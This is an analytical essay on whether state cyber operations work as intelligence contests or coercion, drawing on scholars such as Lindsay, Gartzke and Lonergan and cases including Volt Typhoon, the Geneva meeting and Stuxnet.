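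Fischerkeller and Harknett also use this case to answer Lindsay on scale. Chinese hackers targeted hundreds of companies, perhaps thousands, and many were easy to break into. If enough easy targets hold something valuable, a state can gain a lot without deceiving the best-defended ones.

This is a good reply, but the dollar figures span a very wide range and measure American losses rather than Chinese gains. A company can lose sales because of a stolen design, or spend heavily on better security, while the thief's engineers struggle to build anything from what they took. To show that the thefts shifted power, one would need to know what Chinese firms built with the stolen designs and how much longer they would have taken without them. North Korea is the stronger case because stolen money is useful as soon as it is laundered.

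### Kollars on everybody else

Nina Kollars, of the US Naval War College, accepts that cyber competition is an intelligence competition but thinks her colleagues are focusing on the wrong actors. While looking for an annoying way to pay a parking ticket, she once found that the city's website also showed her everyone else's tickets, with photographs of the cars and the names of the officers who had issued them.

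Kollars argues that states have lost their monopoly on surveillance. Phones, fitness trackers and household appliances constantly produce data, and private companies hold most of it. Maps made from the fitness app Strava's data revealed the locations of military bases.

Private actors can also do damage. Three American students with no connection to any state wrote the Mirai malware and used it to build a botnet, a network of hijacked devices. They wanted to disrupt rival companies that hosted the video game Minecraft and win their customers. After the code became public, other people reused it. In October 2016, a Mirai botnet of tens of thousands of devices flooded Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, with traffic in one of the most disruptive attacks of its kind.

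Rovner partly agrees, writing that states cannot compete in cyberspace without the engineers, firms and volunteers who keep the internet running, and that some governments will try to enlist them. The Binance theft also supports Kollars, because private companies lost the money, traced it and froze much of it, while private criminals laundered it.

But the intelligence thesis is about what states are after when they break into each other's systems, and the number of private players does not show that. Kollars's argument is more about control. A government can promise restraint only on behalf of people it commands, and its rivals may mistake a few students for a foreign intelligence service.

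### Two disputes and one agreement

Much of this debate conflates the question of whether cyber operations are intelligence with the question of whether they can change the balance of power. Answering one does not settle the other. Codebreaking in the Second World War, for example, was plainly both intelligence and important.

Both sides sometimes argue as if deciding whether cyber operations are intelligence also decided how much they matter. Fischerkeller and Harknett say that evading sanctions and paying for nuclear weapons cannot be the effects of mere intelligence operations, but intelligence operations can have large effects. The political scientist Erik Gartzke, who often writes with Lindsay, argues that cyber operations would matter to grand strategy only if they could do what military violence does, such as deter or compel a rival or alter the balance of power. Fischerkeller and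 Harknett reply, more convincingly, that a state can also gain power by accumulating things its rivals fail to protect. North Korea shows that this can happen, at least for a poor and isolated state. Whether its thefts count as intelligence depends mostly on whether one prefers Rovner's definition or Lindsay's.

The two camps agree that what states do in cyberspace outside war and military crises is not mainly coercive. Lindsay thinks deception is better for gaining something now than for threatening future harm, and that clear threats are especially hard to make through cyber operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett think the fait accompli describes most state behaviour better than coercion does. North Korea did not ask Binance or any government for a concession. The monitoring team lists ransomware among the country's ways of raising money, and ransomware is coercive, but the attackers demand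 payment.

This agreement is useful evidence because Fischerkeller and Harknett want to show that cyber operations are powerful, yet they do not attribute that power to threats. It is not conclusive, because both sides rely largely on the same public record and describe what states usually do, which may be less than what they could do. Warner partly disagrees, since he thinks even militarily weak states can now threaten assets vital to a rival government. He also quotes an American military document that calls the methods of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea coercive.

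Cyber Command has not given up on coercion either. Its doctrine of "persistent engagement", which closely matches Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory, calls for contesting rivals continuously so that the burden on them builds up. In 2018 the command said that this could "influence the calculations of our adversaries" and deter aggression. Rovner replied that there is no formula for working out when irritation becomes intolerable.

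## Why a secret capability makes a weak threat

Many scholars think states make few threats through cyberspace because cyber operations lose much of their value once the target knows about them. Another possible explanation is that states have better ways to put pressure on each other.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan made the general case in *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace* (2017). They asked whether a state could use computer networks to meet four requirements of coercion, which closely match those in Schelling's chapters: the harm must outweigh what the target gains by defiance, the threat must be credible, the target must understand it, and compliance must bring safety. In *Cyberspace coercion door IS* (2020), Passchier applied their argument to the Islamic State group and concluded that networks are unsuitable for states trying to meet any of the four. Borghard, who now publishes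 as Erica Lonergan, has since found that many American practitioners remain optimistic about cyber coercion, according to Columbia SIPA's *Professor Erica Lonergan Awarded the 2025 Amos Perlmutter Prize* (2026).

### Parading a missile

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union drove its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and journalists, and let satellites photograph its missile and submarine bases. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why such a secretive country was willing to reveal this. An enemy who knows a great deal about a nuclear missile still can't do much to stop it, and a single missile that gets through can destroy a capital city. Showing the missiles therefore did little to reduce their military value and made Soviet threats more believable.

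A state that wants to prove it has broken into a rival's network has to reveal something specific, such as which system it entered or which flaw it used. The rival's engineers can then repair the flaw or disconnect the system. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that any description detailed enough to convince the target also lets it defeat the threat, a difficulty known as the cyber commitment problem.

The name comes from theories about why wars start. Two governments might both prefer a settlement if they agreed about who would win, but the stronger one may be unable to prove its strength without losing it. Gartzke and Lindsay give the example of Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn the United States that it was able to attack the fleet there, because the Americans could not credibly promise to leave the fleet in place. The target of a cyber threat is in the same position. It may sincerely want to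 negotiate, but it cannot commit to leaving the vulnerability open during the talks.

Gartzke and Lindsay think cyber operations suffer from an extreme version of this problem. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Software flaws sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars on the grey market while they are undisclosed, but are worth almost nothing afterward. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations are much better for "winning" than for "warning". They returned to the problem in a later book chapter, *The Cyber Commitment Problem and the Destabilization of Nuclear Deterrence*.

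Access can also disappear without anyone disclosing it, because the target may update its software, replace a machine or change a password for unrelated reasons. This matters most for deterrence, because a deterrent has to be usable whenever the rival does what it was warned not to do. If routine changes had a 5 per cent chance of closing an access each month, it would have only about a 29 per cent chance of lasting two years. Some accesses last much longer, and Volt Typhoon stayed inside American networks for five years. But an intruder has to keep checking that the access still works, and each check gives the defender another chance to notice.

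### Harm, demands and promises

The target also has to judge how much an attack would hurt, which even the attacker often cannot forecast. Borghard and Lonergan note that shutting down a computer system can look like a quick, inexpensive operation with minor consequences. The serious harm comes later, from whatever depended on the system, so a coercer has to know which systems its rival values and why. Most cyber operations also have fairly small effects that the victim can reverse, according to Lonergan and Poznansky (2023) in *Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?*, so a government might believe a threat and still not care about it.

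Demands are often unclear as well. In a RAND Corporation study, Hodgson, Ma and colleagues (2019) found that in suspected cases of cyber coercion, it was often unclear what the threat was, who had made it and what change they wanted. This did not seem to stop countries from trying. Borghard and Lonergan partly blame the medium, because the origin, recipient and meaning of a signal sent through machines can be unclear. Governments also lack a shared vocabulary. China and the United States failed to agree on one in a joint working group on cybersecurity.

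The objection that cyber operations communicate demands poorly is one of the weaker ones, since an ambassador can deliver a demand in plain language. But a government can hardly send an ambassador to explain its terms while hiding its part in the operation.

A target may also doubt that the sender is willing to act. Lonergan and Poznansky think leaders often choose cyber operations because they want to do something without risking soldiers or a wider conflict. A target that sees this will conclude that the sender does not care enough to take greater risks. Schelling advised governments to commit themselves by giving up the option to retreat, but a government that picks a low-risk, deniable tool can still back down.

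Borghard and Lonergan consider reassurance the hardest requirement. A target has little reason to give in unless it believes the coercer can stop the harm. Stuxnet spread from Iran's equipment to computers around the world, which suggested that its makers had lost control of it. Its makers were reportedly the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged this. A coercer can reassure its target more easily by threatening temporary disruption than permanent destruction, but temporary disruption also hurts less. A government that complies still cannot be sure the intruder has left, because the access that supported the threat is just as useful for spying.

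### Who is making the threat

In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, remarked that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) opens with his remark and analyses the effect on retaliation. An attacker's expected penalty is the penalty from retaliation multiplied by the probability that the victim correctly identifies the attacker. If retaliation would impose a penalty of 50 and the victim has a 20 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, the expected penalty is 10.

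Anonymity helps a spy stay undetected, but it weakens a threat, because the target needs to know which government to satisfy and whether that government has the means and the will to act. Borghard and Lonergan argue that anonymous threats therefore lose credibility. A government can identify itself, but then it gives up its protection against retaliation. That protection may be small anyway. The demand itself is a clue to who sent it, since few governments would want a particular sanction lifted or a particular warship moved.

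Lindsay argues, including in *Tipping the Scales*, an article on attribution and deterrence, that attackers find it harder to stay anonymous when their targets are valuable. If a more valuable target raises the chance of correct attribution from 20 to 90 per cent, the expected penalty in the example rises from 10 to 45. This would help to explain why petty intrusions are constant and destructive attacks on vital systems are rare.

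His argument also weakens the case against cyber coercion a little. To change a government's policy, a state would have to threaten something valuable, and if it attacked such a target it could not expect to remain anonymous for long, so it may as well identify itself. Attribution is therefore a smaller obstacle to serious coercion than the commitment problem, although a coercer that identifies itself still risks reprisals.

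*Extending the 'Attribution Problem'* points out that cyber operations have several stages and purposes and produce their effects indirectly. A victim may therefore know who broke in and still be unable to judge how much of the harm the intruder intended, which makes it hard to respond promptly and proportionately.

### What disclosure costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much disclosure can weaken a threat. Suppose a state has secret access to a system in a rival country, and an attack using that access would do damage D = 100 with probability p = 0.8. If the state attacks without warning, the expected damage is pD = 80.

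Now suppose that the state makes a threat instead, and describes its access in enough detail to be believed. The rival's engineers go looking, and they find and fix the weakness with probability q = 0.9. The damage that the rival can still expect is:

p(1 − q)D = 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8

A rival that compares its losses will accept a demand only if it would lose less than 8 by complying. The same access is worth ten times as much in a surprise attack. For a nuclear missile, q is close to zero because the target can do little with the information, so the threat is worth almost as much as the attack.

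Even 8 is too high unless the rival is certain that refusing will bring an attack and complying will prevent one. Let r be the probability of an attack after a refusal and s the probability of one after compliance. The threat is worth (r − s)p(1 − q)D. If r is 0.75 and s is 0.25, the rival will comply only if it would lose less than 4 by doing so. A state that seems unlikely to follow through, or likely to attack anyway, loses bargaining power even if it keeps its access.

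The sender also has to weigh what it gives up by threatening. In a war, it might value the damage about as much as the rival fears it. It would then prefer a successful threat to a surprise attack only if the concession were worth more than 80 to itself, and the rival would agree only if conceding meant losing less than 8. Few concessions are worth more than ten times as much to one side as to the other. In peacetime the damage may be worth little to the sender, so it loses less by threatening. But Lonergan and Poznansky point out that it may also lose access it could have used to gather intelligence, a loss that rarely arises with bombs.

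Secret cyber capabilities could be dangerous in a crisis. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) warns that states see cyber capabilities as best used in surprise attacks, which tempts them to strike early when war seems likely anyway. Gartzke and Lindsay find a similar logic in CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme from the Cold War whose documents reached East German intelligence. It involved jamming Soviet military communications and sending false orders in computer-simulated voices. They reason that the Soviet Union would have recovered from the disruption and learned how the Americans had done it. The United States would therefore have had only one chance to use these methods, and good reason to combine them with a massive attack.

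Some scholars worry most about a state that secretly disables part of a rival's nuclear command system. The attacker knows that the balance has changed, but the rival doesn't, and it may go on making threats it can no longer carry out. If the rival knew, it might compromise. But the attacker can't reveal the sabotage without losing the advantage, so the two governments enter a crisis with different ideas about who would win.

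### Threats that anyone can make

A state can try to avoid the drawbacks of disclosure by leaving out the details. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry announced that it would be ready to use "the cyber weapon" in operations abroad, without describing any particular weapon. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019) quote this as one of several such statements and note that the major powers keep making them even though nobody can verify them.

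A vague threat gives the rival's engineers little to work with, but a government with no access can make the same threat. Let g be the share of such threats that have a real access behind them. If the rival cannot tell which ones are real, each is worth gpD, or 80g in the example. That is 80 if every threat is genuine, 20 if one in four is, and 8, the same as the detailed threat, if one in ten is. The vague threat is the better choice when g is greater than 1 − q, the probability that a disclosed access survives.

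Successful threats encourage bluffing. Suppose giving in to a demand would mean a loss of 20 for the rival, and it will give in as long as more than a quarter of such threats are real. If it reliably gives in, governments without any access can win the same concession with the same threat. More of them will bluff until no more than a quarter of the threats are real, and the rival will no longer reliably give in. The warning may also prompt the rival to search its networks. If a general search has a 30 per cent chance of finding the access, the value of a threat falls from 20 to 14.

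Gartzke and Lindsay write that vague threats "are not credible because they are indistinguishable from casual bluffing". This seems too strong. They accept that a weak state can gain something by hiding among capable ones, which would be impossible if everyone ignored vague threats. Bluffing may also be rarer than they imply, since a government whose bluff fails is less likely to be believed next time. Vague threats are probably worth something when they come from one of the few states that could plausibly carry them out, but very little when they come from anyone else.

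American policy avoids part of the problem by promising to respond to cyberattacks with "appropriate instruments of U.S. power", which include military force that the United States can show openly.

### What makes a threat worth more

The example depends heavily on q, the chance that a warning lets the target fix the weakness, and 0.9 will often be too high. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that some intrusions are hard to remove quickly, such as those that rely on hardware the defender cannot easily reach. If the engineers have only a 30 per cent chance of closing the access within a week, a threat with a one-week deadline is worth 56. Software owners can also be slow to install patches, so how fast engineers patched Stuxnet's flaws does not show how soon every user was safe.

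Slow repairs help compellence more than deterrence. A compellent threat can come with a short deadline, but a deterrent threat has to stand indefinitely, and the defender can keep working on the problem while it does. AI systems that find software flaws could raise or lower q, since they help both intruders and the people who repair systems.

Ransomware gangs avoid the disclosure problem by doing the damage first and charging to undo it. By the time the victim learns about the intrusion, a patch won't unlock its files. Gartzke and Lindsay think this works when the ransom is lower than the cost of investigating or reinstalling the system, which limits how much the attacker can demand. A state could use the same method against a government, but it would have to inflict harm before it could bargain, and the victim might retaliate.

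Neuman and Poznansky (2016), in *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, suggest that a state with many ways into a rival's networks could instead privately show the rival one undiscovered flaw along with its demand. The rival can fix that flaw, but it now has reason to fear there are others. Giving up something valuable also shows that the sender cares about the dispute, and because the message is private, the rival can give in without public humiliation.

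The coercer's threat can be worth much more in this case. Suppose a state has five accesses like the one in the example and reveals one of them. If the disclosure gives the rival a 30 per cent chance of finding each of the others, the remaining four are together worth 4 × 0.7 × 80, or 224. If the rival thinks it half likely that the others exist, the threat is still worth 112. But the five accesses might all depend on the same way in. If one disclosure gives the rival a 90 per cent chance of finding each of the rest, and the rival still thinks it half likely that they exist, the threat is worth only 16.

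Neuman and Poznansky recognise this danger but reply that attackers increasingly tailor each tool to a particular target, so losing one should not expose the others. But tailored tools take a lot of work to build, so a state that relies on them will have fewer to spare. Neuman and Poznansky admit that states are unlikely to have large stockpiles of the most damaging flaws. They also expect the rival to assume that the remaining tools are at least as good as the one it has seen, but a state down to its last good tool would have the same reason to reveal it.

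Some methods still work after disclosure because they exploit a weakness that the target cannot fully remove. If an intruder got in by tricking an employee, the target can change that employee's password, but another employee may fall for a similar trick. Neuman and Poznansky note that most cyberattacks do not use undisclosed software flaws. The commitment problem is therefore worst for rare, specialised means of access, which tend to be the ones that reach well-guarded systems.

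A general reputation for skill raises the value of vague threats, because a rival will believe more of them. If it thinks that seven in ten of a state's threats are backed by an access, each is worth 56 in the example. Gartzke and Lindsay think the United States probably gained such a reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA. American officials hadn't planned either disclosure, and many condemned both for revealing their methods. It is less clear whether a state can build the same reputation on purpose, through hints or claimed attacks. Gartzke and Lindsay also expect reputation to help mostly with general deterrence, by making rivals wary of serious cyber challenges. It is less useful in a crisis, when the rival needs to know what will happen if it takes a particular step.

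A state that overcame all these problems could still fail, because, as Lonergan and Poznansky point out, threats of every kind often do. Barack Obama's "red line" did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons, although the United States clearly had the weapons to enforce it. Cyber threats look worse beside an ideal threat than beside sanctions or air strikes. Even so, they carry a risk of disclosure on top of the problems that other threats have, and they can probably support only modest demands. Neuman and Poznansky, who are among the more hopeful writers on the subject, doubt that the United States would give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout, but they expect cyber threats to win concessions on lesser interests.

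## Whether states can send signals through secret operations

A government can hide an operation from its own citizens without hiding it from its rival. When Richard Nixon secretly bombed Cambodia, most Americans did not know, but the communist forces being bombed did. This kind of secrecy does not necessarily ruin a threat, because the target already knows about the operation.

### Hidden from the public, visible to the rival

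Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017) argue in *Covert Communication* that states can use covert action to send messages that a rival will understand and believe. Most earlier research treated covert action as something leaders do instead of sending a message.

They think rivals can understand these messages because states share "a basic communicative grammar" for covert activity. Sending rebels anti-aircraft missiles, for example, presumably means something more serious than sending rifles, and an experienced opponent will notice the difference.

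Rivals can also believe the messages, as O'Rourke (2017) explains in *Article Review 76*. A covert operation uses money and equipment that the sender cannot recover, and it risks provoking the rival to escalate. If many people at home oppose getting involved, a leader who goes ahead also shows the rival that he is more willing to take risks than they are.

One of Carson and Yarhi-Milo's cases is Angola, where the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposing sides in a civil war. President Gerald Ford approved secret aid in July 1975, less than three months after the fall of Saigon, when few Americans wanted another distant conflict. Soviet officials could see that somebody was arming their clients' enemies and that Ford was taking a political risk. But in December the Senate voted to cut off the money, so they also learned how little support he had.

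O'Rourke finds the theory persuasive overall but points out that a rival could instead take covert action as a sign that a government doesn't care very much, because it costs less than open intervention, carries less risk of escalation and is easier to abandon. Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that the rival will compare covert action with the leader's other realistic options. If open intervention was impossible, covert action looks bold next to diplomacy or doing nothing.

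This reply works only when open intervention was impossible. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only six overt ones. In Eastern Europe, the United States chose secrecy because it feared a world war. In most of the other cases, including Guatemala and Chile, she found that policymakers thought the stakes too low to justify sending troops, so a rival would have been right to infer weak commitment from those operations.

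She also finds the case studies somewhat circular, because a covert intervention often seems to signal mainly that the state was willing to intervene covertly. Cyber operations have the same problem. A state that breaks into a power company shows that it is willing to do so, but its rival still has to guess whether it would turn off the electricity.

Rivals often keep quiet about each other's covert operations, which helps them limit a war. In an interview with E-International Relations, Carson acknowledged that this silence makes intervention less risky and may therefore encourage it. Lower risk also makes intervention weaker proof of resolve.

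Policymakers have still found the idea attractive. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, favoured answering SolarWinds with measures that Russia would understand but the wider world might not see. He thought they would best clarify "what the United States believes are in bounds and out of bounds". Poznansky, who quotes him, cautions that such measures might not deter Russia or seem credible to it.

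### What a state can afford to show

In *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), Green and Long suggest that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret capability should consider how unique it is and how easily the rival could counter it. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), concludes that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it and when the rival might struggle to respond.

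In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by making the submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, and the Americans needed years to recover even part of what they had lost. In 1983 the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence communications to prove that Moscow was lying about how a Korean airliner had come down. The interception method was useful but not unique. Changing the Soviet procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the air defence forces were likely to resist.

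Under these conditions, whether a state should reveal its cyber access depends on the kind of access. A single way into a military command system may be irreplaceable, and the rival might close it with one repair, so a state should hide it. A state with hundreds of ways into small, badly protected utilities can reveal some of them without giving up the whole capability, because it can tolerate losing a few and many owners will take a long time to fix the rest. However, each of these is less impressive by itself.

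A state can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this in the 1980s by letting the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked while feeding it misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering the aircraft. This is probably harder with cyber operations, because an intruder's tools and traces are in the rival's network, where engineers can study them, whereas the aircraft stayed in American hangars. Other states might also copy what they find. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), a published exchange on Green and Long's article, is about the spread of technology.

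Secrecy inside a government can also make signaling harder. Green and Long describe American war games in which officers had to take on trust secret capabilities that one participant called "magic pixie dust". A diplomat delivering a warning may know as little about the capability behind it.

Attackers can also claim responsibility after an attack, which Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski call voluntary attribution in *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018). They argue that states are most likely to claim an attack when they want to coerce the victim, and that states will make the claim privately. Hacktivists and other non-state groups tend to make public claims because they want to show off their skills, influence opinion and attract recruits.

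A private claim of responsibility identifies the attacker without putting either side under public pressure to stand firm. It also avoids much of the cyber commitment problem, since the attacker has already used the access. But outsiders rarely hear about private claims, so nobody knows how often states make them.

### What the agencies found

Volt Typhoon is the best-documented case in which a state may have sent a message through a secret intrusion. Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, first described the group publicly in May 2023. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft had only medium confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. The American agencies, which had investigated inside the victims' networks, were more confident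 by February 2024.

They gave their reasons in the joint advisory, CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. The intruders stole passwords and studied how the networks worked, but then did very little. Security companies had likewise reported that the group did not steal data as spies usually do. It returned to the same organisations over several years, apparently to check that it could still get in. Some were small, had weak security, and provided services to larger organisations or important locations.

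The intruders were also interested in the equipment that controls physical machinery. In one case they had reached one control system and could have moved to a second. Such access could let them interfere with server room cooling, or with energy and water supplies.

Ordinary spying explains these choices poorly, because a small water company has few secrets that Beijing would want. By contrast, another Chinese operation, Salt Typhoon, entered the networks of American telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. Its operators could listen to unencrypted calls and read text messages, some of them from the 2024 presidential campaigns. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) calls this classic espionage, which paid off immediately. Volt Typhoon's access was valuable mainly for what China might do with it later.

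Bamber and Shelley still call Volt Typhoon a "long-running espionage campaign", even though they report the assessment that it was preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. Descriptions of "time bombs" and "booby traps" are also a little misleading. According to CISA, the group rarely used malware once inside a network and relied mostly on stolen accounts, so someone would probably still have had to log in to cause damage.

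### The meeting in Geneva

In December 2024, about a dozen American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for half a day. The following April, the Wall Street Journal reported what they had discussed in *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025), citing anonymous current and former American officials.

By their account, the Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to pre-position in civilian infrastructure, or how far the United States would see it as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing. Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at the Chinese foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military support for Taiwan, but he did not say that China was responsible.

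Wang's remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans in the room took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan. They were startled because Chinese officials had usually blamed criminals or accused the United States of imagining things. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told the newspaper that an official would probably say such a thing only on instructions from the top. If Cary is right, Wang also answered the American question about whether Xi knew.

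China has never accepted this version of events. In 2023 its foreign ministry called the first allegations a "collective disinformation campaign", according to Caixin's *Beijing Dismisses Western Intelligence Allegations of Chinese Hacking* (2023). In April 2024 a Chinese government agency and a security company claimed that Volt Typhoon was really a ransomware gang called Dark Power, as HITB's *China urges U.S. to immediately stop cyberattacks against China* reports. The ministry rejected the Geneva story the day after it appeared, according to Global Times' *'Distortion of facts'* (2025).

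Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the story "complete disinformation" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report*, 2025). In the same answer, he complained about American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and said that any attempt to use Taiwan to contain China was "doomed to fail". He therefore discussed hacking and Taiwan together in public while denying that Wang had linked them in private, although the reporter had asked about both.

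A public denial does not rule out a private signal. It may even make one safer to send. *Denying the Obvious*, a study of operations that are covert in name only, finds that denials help to prevent escalation, although Pischedda and Cheon had earlier found no significant effect. Still, the whole account of the signal comes from the people who received it. Wang may have meant to threaten the United States, or he may only have been making excuses for something his hosts had already exposed. ​

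### A war plan, a warning or both

Volt Typhoon's secrecy is the best evidence that it was preparing for war. The group had been active since at least mid-2021 and took great care to stay hidden. A government that wanted to frighten its rival would have needed the rival to notice. Some of the victims were in Guam, which has major American military bases. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes Volt Typhoon in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* as a military operation run by the cyber unit of China's armed forces. He also noted in 2025 that China had not used the access to cause damage and that the US government saw no sign that it intended to.

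The case for a deterrent signal rests mostly on the Geneva meeting. The civilian targets lend it some support, since cutting off water to households would do more to pressure politicians than to stop a fleet. But American officials expected attacks on infrastructure to "impede military readiness" as well as endanger civilians, according to TSA, and bases often depend on the same utilities as the towns around them. The targets alone therefore can't show whether a signal was intended.

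Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap* (2026), a report for the Council on Foreign Relations, think China wants both leverage in peacetime and the ability to cause havoc in a war. This is the most plausible reading, but China probably didn't have both purposes from the start. It seems to have built the access for a conflict and then, after the Americans found it, used the discovery to issue a warning. By December 2024 China gave up very little by issuing the warning, because the United States had already disclosed the intrusions.

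Later events suggest that the exposure did not hurt China much either. In August 2026, American authorities disrupted a years-long Chinese-backed campaign against power companies and the Department of Energy, according to *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026). *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two months later, researchers described a second hidden network that Volt Typhoon had built after the American crackdown on its first. It ran through hijacked devices that the group replaced quickly. The group had used it to enter hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026).

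This is roughly what Green and Long's conditions predict. China could replace any access it lost, and the defenders were slow, so it could let the Americans know about the capability without losing much. But it hid the new network just as carefully as the old one, which fits preparation for war better than an effort to be noticed.

### What came across in Geneva

The Americans already knew that China could get into their infrastructure and that it was angry about Taiwan. They left Geneva with a fairly clear idea that the two were connected. Cary thought China wanted American officials to know that it had the capability and was "willing to use it". A hint was enough to convey this, and it was useful to a government wondering how dangerous a war over Taiwan would be.

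A hint was much less useful for telling the United States what to do. Wang reportedly linked the hacking to military support for Taiwan, which could mean arms sales, training, public promises of help or all of these. American officials thought he wanted to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, which is a different demand, since the United States could meet it and still sell Taiwan weapons.

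He also left the threshold unclear. Nobody has reported him saying whether China would attack when American ships approached Taiwan, when they opened fire or at some earlier point. Schelling recognised that some vagueness can help a deterrent, but here it would make an accident more likely. In a crisis, an American utility might find an intruder and be unable to tell whether the intruder was renewing an old password or preparing to shut down the pumps. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of Chinese and American views and practices, notes that scholars disagree about whether states would respond to such a discovery with force, and concludes that the risk of unintended escalation "cannot be dismissed".

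China may face the same uncertainty. In October 2025 it accused the NSA of breaking into its national time centre, which serves industries including finance, power, transport and defence. Fortune (2025) reported that China said it had evidence but did not publish any. If the accusation is true, Chinese officials have to decide whether the Americans were spying, preparing for war or sending a message. Some American officials have suggested deterring Volt Typhoon through "mutually assured disruption", which means threatening comparable damage in China. Lonergan and Poznansky point out that the United States would have to make this threat credible in advance, which is notoriously difficult in cyberspace.

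Reassurance is the weakest part of the Geneva message. Nothing in the reports suggests that Wang offered to withdraw the hackers if the United States changed its policy, and the Americans would have struggled to verify such a promise. By the time of the meeting, Volt Typhoon had probably begun building its second network.

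## Sabotage as damage done and as damage threatened

A state that wants to slow down a rival's weapons programme can break its machines. It doesn't have to make a demand or identify itself, and it will probably do better if the rival never learns why the machines broke. This is brute force in Schelling's sense, even when it is covert. Sabotage becomes coercive only when the saboteur uses the damage to bargain, and to do that it must let the rival know about the attacks and what would end them. A state that has successfully sabotaged a programme may therefore still be unable to use the threat of sabotage to bargain.

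### Adding to friction

Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, describe sabotage as a way of turning friction into a weapon. Friction is the ordinary inefficiency of any organisation, caused by problems such as technical faults and quarrels between colleagues. A saboteur makes it worse from the inside. During the Second World War, an American field manual for saboteurs recommended misfiling important documents and following every regulation to the letter.

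Saboteurs have to get in unnoticed, as spies do, but their work has visible results. Rovner and colleagues think sabotage is of limited use for coercion because a deniable operation has to be small, and a small operation does too little harm to make the target change its policy. Western officials suspect Russia of setting a series of fires in countries that support Ukraine, but the fires have caused trivial damage compared with the war and have done little to reduce that support.

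Sabotage can still support coercion by other means. In the 1960s the CIA allegedly sabotaged British buses on their way to Cuba, which was under an American embargo. Cuba already knew from the embargo what the United States wanted, and the sabotage made the embargo harder to evade.

Rovner and colleagues also suggest that sabotage might deter a war. If a state's equipment keeps failing in exercises, its leaders may stop expecting a quick victory, especially if they work out that a rival caused the failures. This is closer to deterrence by denial than to a threat of punishment, because the leaders hold back for fear of losing. It would work best between evenly matched states, since a state with much larger forces can put up with some breakdowns.

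### Stuxnet

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium needed for reactors and bombs. In the mid-2000s, George W. Bush's administration wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme. It could support an Israeli air strike or rely on diplomacy, which might not reassure Israel. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) recounts how a cyber operation called Olympic Games gave Bush a third option. Barack Obama continued it, reportedly because he feared that Israel would attack before sanctions and negotiations had time to work.

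The malware later named Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges until many broke, while showing the operators old readings that looked normal. The main aim was to gain time, and the published accounts do not describe any demand attached to the damage.

The planners also made use of the fact that centrifuges often break anyway. They spread the damage out because sudden, widespread destruction would have looked like an attack. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10 per cent of centrifuges would normally fail, compared with perhaps more than 20 per cent during the attack. On those figures, about half the broken machines would have broken without sabotage, so the engineers could learn very little from a single failure. One participant in the operation said the failures were supposed to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". Iranian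 officials shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists.

After the malware spread beyond Natanz, a Belarusian antivirus company detected it on 17 June 2010, as Maschmeyer recounts in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad acknowledged that a computer worm had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges.

### How much time it bought

Aanonsen cites an estimate that Stuxnet destroyed more than a thousand centrifuges. But Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose from 80 to 120 kilograms during the attack, according to international inspectors' figures quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank. Iran's stockpile grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

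The Cato Institute suggests that the Stuxnet attack spurred Iran to produce more. The figures cannot establish this, because Iran was trying to expand production anyway and might have produced even more without the attack. They do show that Stuxnet didn't stop enrichment. Jon Lindsay, whom the Cato Institute also quotes, judges that it caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best.

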